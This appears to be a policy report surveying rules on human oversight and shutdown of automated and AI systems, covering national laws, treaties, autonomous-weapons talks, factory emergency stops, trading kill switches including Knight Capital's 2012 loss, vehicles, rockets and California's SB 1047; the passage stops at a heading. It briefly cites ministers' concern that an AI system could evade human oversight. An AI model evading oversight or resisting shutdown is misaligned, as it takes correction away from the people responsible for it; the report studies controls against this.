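Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels by their impact on people. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is an internal rule that covers only federal bodies and carries no fines. A bill covering private companies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

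American states have taken a similar approach to health insurance. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. Texas prohibits automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part, but allows them for administrative support and fraud detection. Nebraska's law is weaker because it only prevents AI from being the sole basis for a denial. This raises the same problem as the word "solely" in European data protection law.

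These laws mostly let insurers approve treatment automatically. The European Commission drew the same distinction between approvals and refusals for loans in 1992, and it makes sense here because an approved patient seldom needs protection from the approval. A clinician who has to sign hundreds of refusals may still defer to the software. But the professional duties that come with her licence give her some reason to resist it, which a recruiter or loan officer lacks.

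### Review after the decision

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing. A presidential measure removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of the human review requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. A person refused a loan by an automated system can still request a review, but the law allows another program to carry it out.

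Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would bring back human review for high-risk systems, taking account of context, risk and the state of the technology. It would also require human supervision of those systems in terms close to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

California's regulations on automated decision-making let consumers opt out before a significant decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. According to DLA Piper (2026), a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. The rules apply only where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who can interpret the output considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

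Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further. It imposed duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and required appeals to allow human review if technically feasible. The act never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's case could delay the new law.

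Under Colorado's new law, someone who receives an adverse decision that technology "materially influenced" can have inaccurate data corrected and ask for meaningful human review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the business owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The old law required review where technically feasible, and a business would have struggled to argue that it wasn't, since a company can nearly always find someone to read a file. Under the new test, a lender that refuses thousands of applications has a better chance of arguing that reviews cost too much.

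Colorado's rules, unlike California's, cover tools that only assist a human decision-maker. But the law firm Proskauer notes that they exclude tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for certain kinds of human review. A tool that ranks CVs is probably covered, while one that only summarises them may not be, even if it omits a qualification that would have got an applicant the job.

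### What US federal agencies must do

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. According to the National Law Review's summary, agencies must test a system before using it, assess its impact, train staff, provide safeguards for human intervention, and offer remedies or appeals to people affected by its decisions. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe.

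The memorandum requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that performs badly, and to stop or pause any that does not meet the minimum requirements. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline passed in April 2026. Agencies can also grant themselves waivers, which reduce protection for the people affected. They must report each waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly with a justification.

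### China's binding rules and its voluntary framework

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. These rights are close to those in Article 22 of the GDPR.

China's more specific rules use human intervention to control what AI systems publish. The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require platforms to set up "manual intervention" for prominent places such as home pages and trending lists, so that they show content in line with mainstream values. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop producing and transmitting it, correct the model, and report to the authorities. Both sets of rules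 are binding, but they do much less to protect people affected by automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, addresses loss of control more directly. It calls for people to keep ultimate control of AI systems and for emergency mechanisms that let them step in under extreme conditions. But it is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

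### Who gets a person, and when

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What it demands | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop high-impact AI or build services on it | Human supervision and a published supervisor's name | Up to 30 million won for defying an order |
| Vietnam, AI law | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Ability to oversee and intervene | Fines left to the government; deployers liable for damage |
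| Brazil, data protection law | Organisations controlling the data | Review on request, possibly by a machine | Up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per breach |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law | Organisations handling the data | Right to refuse a solely automated decision | Up to ¥50 million or 5% of turnover in serious cases |
| Canada, federal directive | Federal bodies | Human final decision at the top two impact levels | Internal measures only |
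| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Human oversight, appeals, an end to non-compliant use | No fine |
| California, automated decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Opt-out, or appeal to a person | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Businesses using the technology | Human review if commercially reasonable | Up to $20,000 per violation |
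| California, SB 1120 | Health insurers | Decision by a licensed clinician | Set by state regulators |

The strongest requirements preserve legal authority that people held long before software was introduced. Doctors already had authority over medical necessity, and public officials over benefits, and a legislature can preserve that authority without defining "effective oversight". Rejecting a job applicant requires no licence, and none of these laws requires a private employer to have a person make every rejection. Applicants can usually expect an appeal at most.

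Appeals are cheaper for businesses and easier for politicians to agree on, which may explain why Colorado kept one while dropping much else. Britain's recent reform also relies on intervention after the decision. The duties in Korea and Vietnam apply even when nobody complains, so they are better suited to faults that affect thousands of people. But neither country specifies what share of errors supervisors must catch, and Korea's clearest provision for a stop control is only a recommendation.

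### Are other countries copying the EU?

Vietnam's AI law is largely modelled on the EU's AI Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of its concepts as lifted from the Act. Like the Act, the law distinguishes between providers and deployers. Brazil's bill also borrows heavily from the Act. The National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026) notes that Colorado's original law resembled the Act in regulating "high-risk" systems, but the law that replaced it abandoned that approach.

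South Korea followed the EU only in part. Its ministry used the EU Act, including Article 14's stop function, as a main reference for the guideline, along with an American risk management framework and a Korean development guide. But the Korean Act bans no AI practices, and its maximum fine is far smaller than the EU's. South Korean lawmakers had also introduced an AI bill in 2021, the year the European Commission published its draft.

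Other rules have different origins. Canada's directive predates the Commission's draft by two years. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the American federal rules to a decade of work by civil society, industry and academics, which led to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The basic requirements survived under the Trump administration, which was hostile to much other AI regulation, so they evidently didn't depend on European influence.

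The claim is therefore strongest for vocabulary and the design of duties, and weakest for enforcement. It also does not account for timing, since the oversight duties in Korea and Vietnam have begun to apply while the EU has postponed its own. Companies may learn how to comply with rules like Article 14 in Korea and Vietnam before they have to do so in the EU.

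## What have states promised each other about human control of AI?

States have promised each other much less about human control of AI than many of them require of companies at home. They have negotiated one binding treaty, which is not yet in force, and a series of declarations that no court can enforce. The treaty excludes national defence, and in November 2026 governments again failed to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons.

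### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations. The convention sets out principles and largely lets each country choose how to put them into practice.

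Article 8 of the convention requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. It doesn't specify who must oversee AI systems, so a regulator that inspects them might be enough. Article 14 requires parties to ensure that people have effective remedies when AI violates their human rights, and enough information to contest a decision. Article 15 adds "effective procedural guarantees" where a system significantly affects those rights. The convention comes closest to a right to a human decision here, because its non-binding explanatory report gives human review before or after the decision as an example of such a guarantee.

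No article of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires anyone to be able to switch a system off. Article 16 requires a government to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against one.

The convention applies fully to public authorities, but each party chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU declared that it would implement the convention for companies through the AI Act. So if a private bank in the EU refuses someone a loan, the treaty gives them little that EU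 law doesn't already provide.

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence agency could put people on a watch list without human review and not breach the convention, though it might breach older human rights treaties.

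In October 2026, the treaty database listed 21 signatories to the convention, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. Even if the other four had all come in December 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027. Until the convention is in force, a country that has signed it need only avoid defeating its purpose. After that, its parties will report to one another on what they have done, but the convention creates no court to hear complaints.

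### Declarations without legal force

| Text | Who accepted it | What it contains on human control |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | The members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and some others | People can override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | The 193 members of the UN's education, science and culture agency | "As a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI |
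| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A warning about "unintended issues of control"; a call to address human oversight |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first | No development or deployment of a model if its developer can't keep severe risks below set thresholds |

The OECD's wording comes closest to a shutdown requirement. The 2019 version asked vaguely for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision calls for mechanisms that range from correcting one output to permanently retiring a system. It applies to all AI systems, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk ones. But it calls for these mechanisms only "as appropriate", and the OECD cannot penalise a government that ignores them.

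UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their national authorities within a year and report on what they have done, but they do not have to follow it. The words "as a rule" also leave room for exceptions. A system that decided by itself which caller got the last available ambulance would seem to go against the text, while one that advised a dispatcher would not, even if the dispatcher always followed its advice.

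At Bletchley Park in England, governments mainly agreed to study the risks and cooperate. The Seoul commitments are more concrete, but companies made them, and each company sets its own thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement in Seoul that recognised an AI system's ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of severe risk. They did not agree on what to do about a model that had this ability.

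Later summits gave less attention to control. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. The voluntary declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 is largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

### How much control over a weapon is enough?

The best-known rule on autonomous weapons is a US policy rather than an international promise: Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require an operator to approve each target. A commander who sends a weapon into a defined area for an hour, knowing what it will attack there, may already have exercised enough judgment.

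The directive includes a kind of stop rule. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is internal policy, a later administration can rewrite it without consulting other countries.

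Many other governments and campaign groups want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Supporters generally mean that an operator must understand the weapon and its surroundings, and that there must be limits on where and how long it operates. American officials have objected that controlling a weapon is only one way of carrying out a commander's intentions. A missile that steers itself may hit the right target more often than one a person steers.

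That objection is reasonable for steering, but it doesn't settle who should choose the target. An operator watching 50 drones may formally control each of them without having time to assess any, so the campaigners have a point in asking for "meaningful" control. But their term is imprecise too, and both sides' wording leaves the hard part to later negotiation.

China avoids much of this dispute by defining autonomous weapons narrowly. According to Breaking Defense, a defence news outlet, Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can terminate it once it is running. China can therefore support a ban that would cover hardly any weapon an army might want. Under this definition, adding an off switch would take a weapon outside the ban, even if nobody had time to use the switch.

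### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement, but only by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, 42 countries called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Support had grown to more than 70 countries a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

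The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating. On its opening day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist binding rules. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states weakened the text. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is detailed. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, its supporters gave up the word "protocol" and then any assurance that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions".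 Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and states would only "elaborate" an instrument.

The final decision gives them until 2028 to do so. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. States have moved forward slightly, because they are now supposed to draw up an instrument, while under the 2023 mandate they had to draw up only elements of one. They have no duty to limit any weapon, and Russia or the United States can block the result again in two years.

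The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere, as governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did when they left the same forum and agreed their own treaty in 1997. Most countries have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set strong rules but leave out the countries building the most advanced weapons.

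### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest understanding between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

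Neither the United States nor China seems to have given anything up by agreeing to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI this power. The agreement also covers only the decision itself. Two months earlier, a summit in Seoul on military AI had produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that also covered the steps informing such a decision. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign it. The difference could be vital because, if an AI early-warning system falsely reported incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but on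 false information.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A channel helps the two governments talk after an incident, but it doesn't require either of them to keep a person in control beforehand.

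Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The passage presents this as Xi's position and doesn't mention military decisions. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as far apart on international rules.

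The account of the military agreement comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him using "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

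These are different promises. Taken literally, the first would require a person to be involved when software chose a route for a supply truck, while the last would let drones select their own targets once a general had ordered the operation. A written text might have resolved this, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, over a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now, it rests on one American official's account of a conversation.

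### Do such promises become law?

These texts arguably commit states to very little. Two years after the Council of Europe opened its convention for signature, no individual country had ratified it, and the EU had promised to apply it to companies through a law it already had. In Geneva, diplomats removed the wording that would have created duties.

The opposite view is that non-binding texts supply wording and ideas that legislators later make binding. For example, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use definitions of an AI system close to the OECD's. The EU's own ethics guidelines became part of Article 14 in five years. Sixteen months after companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to do so.

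Similar wording doesn't prove influence, however. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act provided for a stop button three years before the OECD added language on overriding and decommissioning, so the OECD may well have followed the EU.

Non-binding texts have mostly become law where a government was willing to regulate companies anyway. There is much less evidence of this happening with texts that would restrain a government's own armed forces. The AI Act exempts military systems, and the convention excludes defence. "Empty" is therefore too harsh a word for the OECD's principles, but it fairly describes the Geneva decision unless the talks produce something by 2028.

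Campaigners have asked for much more. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. One example the organisers gave was a ban on developing any AI system that people could not immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of it. Unlike Article 14, this ban would apply during development. It would also apply to armies as well as companies if governments allowed no exemption. It would need a test of whether a system could be terminated, and governments would have to let outsiders check the results. As of early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such limit.

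## How do mandatory stops work in machines, markets and vehicles?

Regulators required emergency stops in factories, share trading and at launch sites years before the EU's AI Act required a stop function for some AI systems. The rules differ because the hazards differ. A circular saw is safe once its blade stops, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than when it was moving.

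### Factory machines

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, requires most machines sold in the EU to have at least one emergency stop. This is typically a mushroom-shaped push button like the one in the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices*. A regulation adopted in 2023 will replace the directive in January 2027 and keeps the requirement.

Under the new European Union regulation, the device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Once someone has pressed it, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it may allow the machine to be restarted but must not itself restart it. The AI Act's provision on stop buttons has no such rule about restarting.

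An emergency stop must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. If a conveyor would keep pushing metal sheets into a stopped press, for example, the press's emergency stop must halt the conveyor too. Once someone has given the stop command, a power cut or lost network connection must not prevent the machine from stopping.

Manufacturers may not use an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. An emergency stop helps only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button in time, and an industrial press can crush a hand in a fraction of a second. The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on portable hand-held tools or on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

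ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, requires the button to be red and to work with a single movement. The stop command must override the machine's other functions without disabling protective ones, such as the release of a trapped person. A second standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | How the machine stops | Where it suits | Where it could injure someone |
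|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once, then coasts or brakes mechanically | A light conveyor that halts almost immediately | A heavy grinding wheel that would spin on for a minute |
| 1 | Its motors brake it under power, and then the power goes off | The same grinding wheel | A machine whose faulty motor controller keeps it running |
| 2 | Its motors brake it, and the power stays on | A short pause while a worker loads a part | A repair, because a fault could start the machine again |

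An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the hazard, but sometimes neither is enough. If a robot holds a car door with an electromagnet, either category of stop could drop the door on someone, so the designer needs a gripper that holds without power. Category 1 also relies on the motor controller for a few seconds, and the controller may be what failed. Designers therefore often add a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped.

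The 2023 regulation adds rules for machines that move without a driver, such as warehouse robots. If such a machine needs a remote supervisor, the supervisor's controls may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is off. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if no valid signal arrives within a set time, for example because the radio link has failed. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must still keep it within its defined task and space.

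### Trading systems

A trading firm can cancel an order that is waiting at an exchange, but it generally can't take back a completed trade. American law therefore concentrates on orders that have not yet left the broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the rule's requirements. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous, such as duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

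The EU also requires limits on orders, and adds a "kill functionality". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, since otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty algorithm. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls can withstand twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

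ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may meet the rule with several switches and procedures, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders immediately. Cancelling orders doesn't stop an algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm must also be able to switch the algorithm off when necessary in stressed markets. As a fallback, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires the exchange to be able to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so.

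Many firms buy or rent their algorithms. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that a firm should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. Article 14 of the AI Act does not settle whether this should be possible for the high-risk systems it covers, which do not currently include algorithmic trading.

The briefing also calls for "hard blocks", limits that traders can't override themselves. It draws on a review that followed a flash crash in Nordic share markets in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created a $444 billion order. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked part of the order, but that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled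 the rest.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. During most of the trading day, US exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they halt trading until the next day. Regulators introduced such circuit breakers after the October 1987 crash, and the breakers halted trading four times in March 2020.

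A pause in trading gives people time to check their information and look for buyers. But if traders see prices nearing the threshold, they may rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended the mechanism.

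### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A halt triggered by a market index does little to stop a fault at one firm. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its software quickly enough. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for about a year. The following account comes from the SEC's order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

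The fault was years old. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

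Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July 2012. The code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

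When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits, and fell behind as the volume grew.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

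Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

The account that accumulated these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Even a limit of $500 million for the whole firm would have stopped the orders in under four minutes. Knight evidently knew how to build such a control, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

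An automatic limit would probably have helped Knight more than a kill switch. A kill switch would have cancelled unexecuted orders but not reversed the millions of trades already made, and someone would first have had to decide to use it. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause, though they could have disconnected the router without finding it.

The SEC found that Knight's reviews confirmed existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. It fixed that fault but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

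Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Its trading loss was nearly 40 times as large and probably did more than the penalty to persuade other brokers to install working limits.

### Cars

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stays ready to take over. The driver can override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, but the system may weaken or suppress an input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision.

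When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the system normally begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on the hazard lights and braking to a stop at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. Since 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. At that speed the car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds, then needs at least another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop.

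An instant safety stop could be more dangerous than one that takes half a kilometre. Cutting power to the system would leave nobody steering the car. If the car instead braked as hard as it could, a driver 36 metres behind who took 1.5 seconds to react would travel 54 metres before braking. With equally good brakes, he would hit the car in front. A gentler stop lets him make up for his reaction time by braking harder than the car ahead.

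A car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard, and later amendments to the regulation let the system change lanes to reach a safer place. Pulling over can also be the wrong response. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, and California suspended the company's driverless permits.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A forum official expected them to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*). These vehicles may have no driver to take over, so they must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by themselves. Under proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this means a full stop with the parking brake on, and how the vehicle gets there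 depends on the situation and the vehicle's abilities.

Where a vehicle stops has proved harder to regulate. Two months before the vote, SAE, an engineering standards body, noted in *ADS* (2026) that the draft did not define an unsafe place to stop or require a report when a vehicle stopped in one. A car that stopped on a level crossing would apparently have reached its mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed guidance that vehicles must aim to stop somewhere safe that complies with traffic rules.

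The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is understandable, because no test track can reproduce every road, but it makes compliance harder to judge than for a factory machine, where an inspector can press the stop button and time how long the machine takes to stop.

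### Rockets

A rocket cannot stop in mid-air, so its safe state is to come down where it is unlikely to hit anyone, such as an empty stretch of sea. If it veers off course, a flight termination system shuts down its engines or blows it apart so that the debris falls in such an area.

American rules have traditionally divided the job of ending a rocket's flight between a termination system on the rocket and a command system on the ground. The termination system has its own receivers and batteries because the rocket's guidance computer may be the part that has failed. The whole ground system has to be dependable, and under the federal rules reproduced on CustomsMobile that system includes switches, software, transmitters and antennas, along with the power supply and air conditioning they need.

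The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required each of the two systems to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95% confidence level. If each just met that figure and they failed independently, both would work about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), or all but about one in every 500 attempts to destroy a rocket.

Proving such a figure by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row, because a system with a reliability of exactly 0.999 has a 5% chance of passing that many. No company could run that many tests with complete rockets. The rules therefore required operators to look for single points of failure and to combine evidence about the components in a statistical model. This analysis produces only a prediction, but operators have to show the reasoning behind it.

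Newer rules require more reliable systems when the danger is greater. According to the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on aborting flights needs a highly reliable abort system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator does not control. If the average is between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough.

A termination system can activate and still not work in time. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the explosive charges went off but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight.

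### Conditions for a working stop

Five conditions recur across these fields, although most were missing at Knight. It is much less certain that an advanced AI system could meet these conditions.

| Condition | A rule that provides for it | A failure where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A known safe state | The gentle stop in UN Regulation 157 | Cruise's car treated pulling over as safe with a person underneath |
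| A channel independent of the failing controller | Separate receivers and batteries for rocket termination | Knight had no adequate check between its router and the exchanges |
| A person or automatic trigger with authority to stop | The EU rule that one decision must withdraw all orders | Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect |
| Regular tests | Annual stress tests of trading controls | Knight never retested Power Peg after moving its counter |
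| A defined set of equipment to stop | Emergency stops that also halt connected machines | Knight did not know that its eighth server was running old code |

Authority needs to be assigned carefully, because people can have too little power to stop a system or too much power to keep it running. Knight's technicians lacked clear authority to stop the router, while Citigroup's trader had too much power to carry on after a warning. The machinery rules handle this well by making a machine easy to stop and requiring a deliberate act to restart it. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, apply the same idea to trading.

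That arrangement suits a factory, where an unnecessary stop usually only reduces production. It suits a motorway or a stock market less well, because an unnecessary stop there can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Regulators in those fields have therefore had to specify who may order a stop, how to carry it out and sometimes how long it should last.

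## What was California's full shutdown requirement, and what did later laws keep?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, and to have that ability in place before training began. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California and New York have since passed laws that cover many of the same companies, but neither law requires a developer to be able to shut down its models.

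### What a developer had to be able to stop

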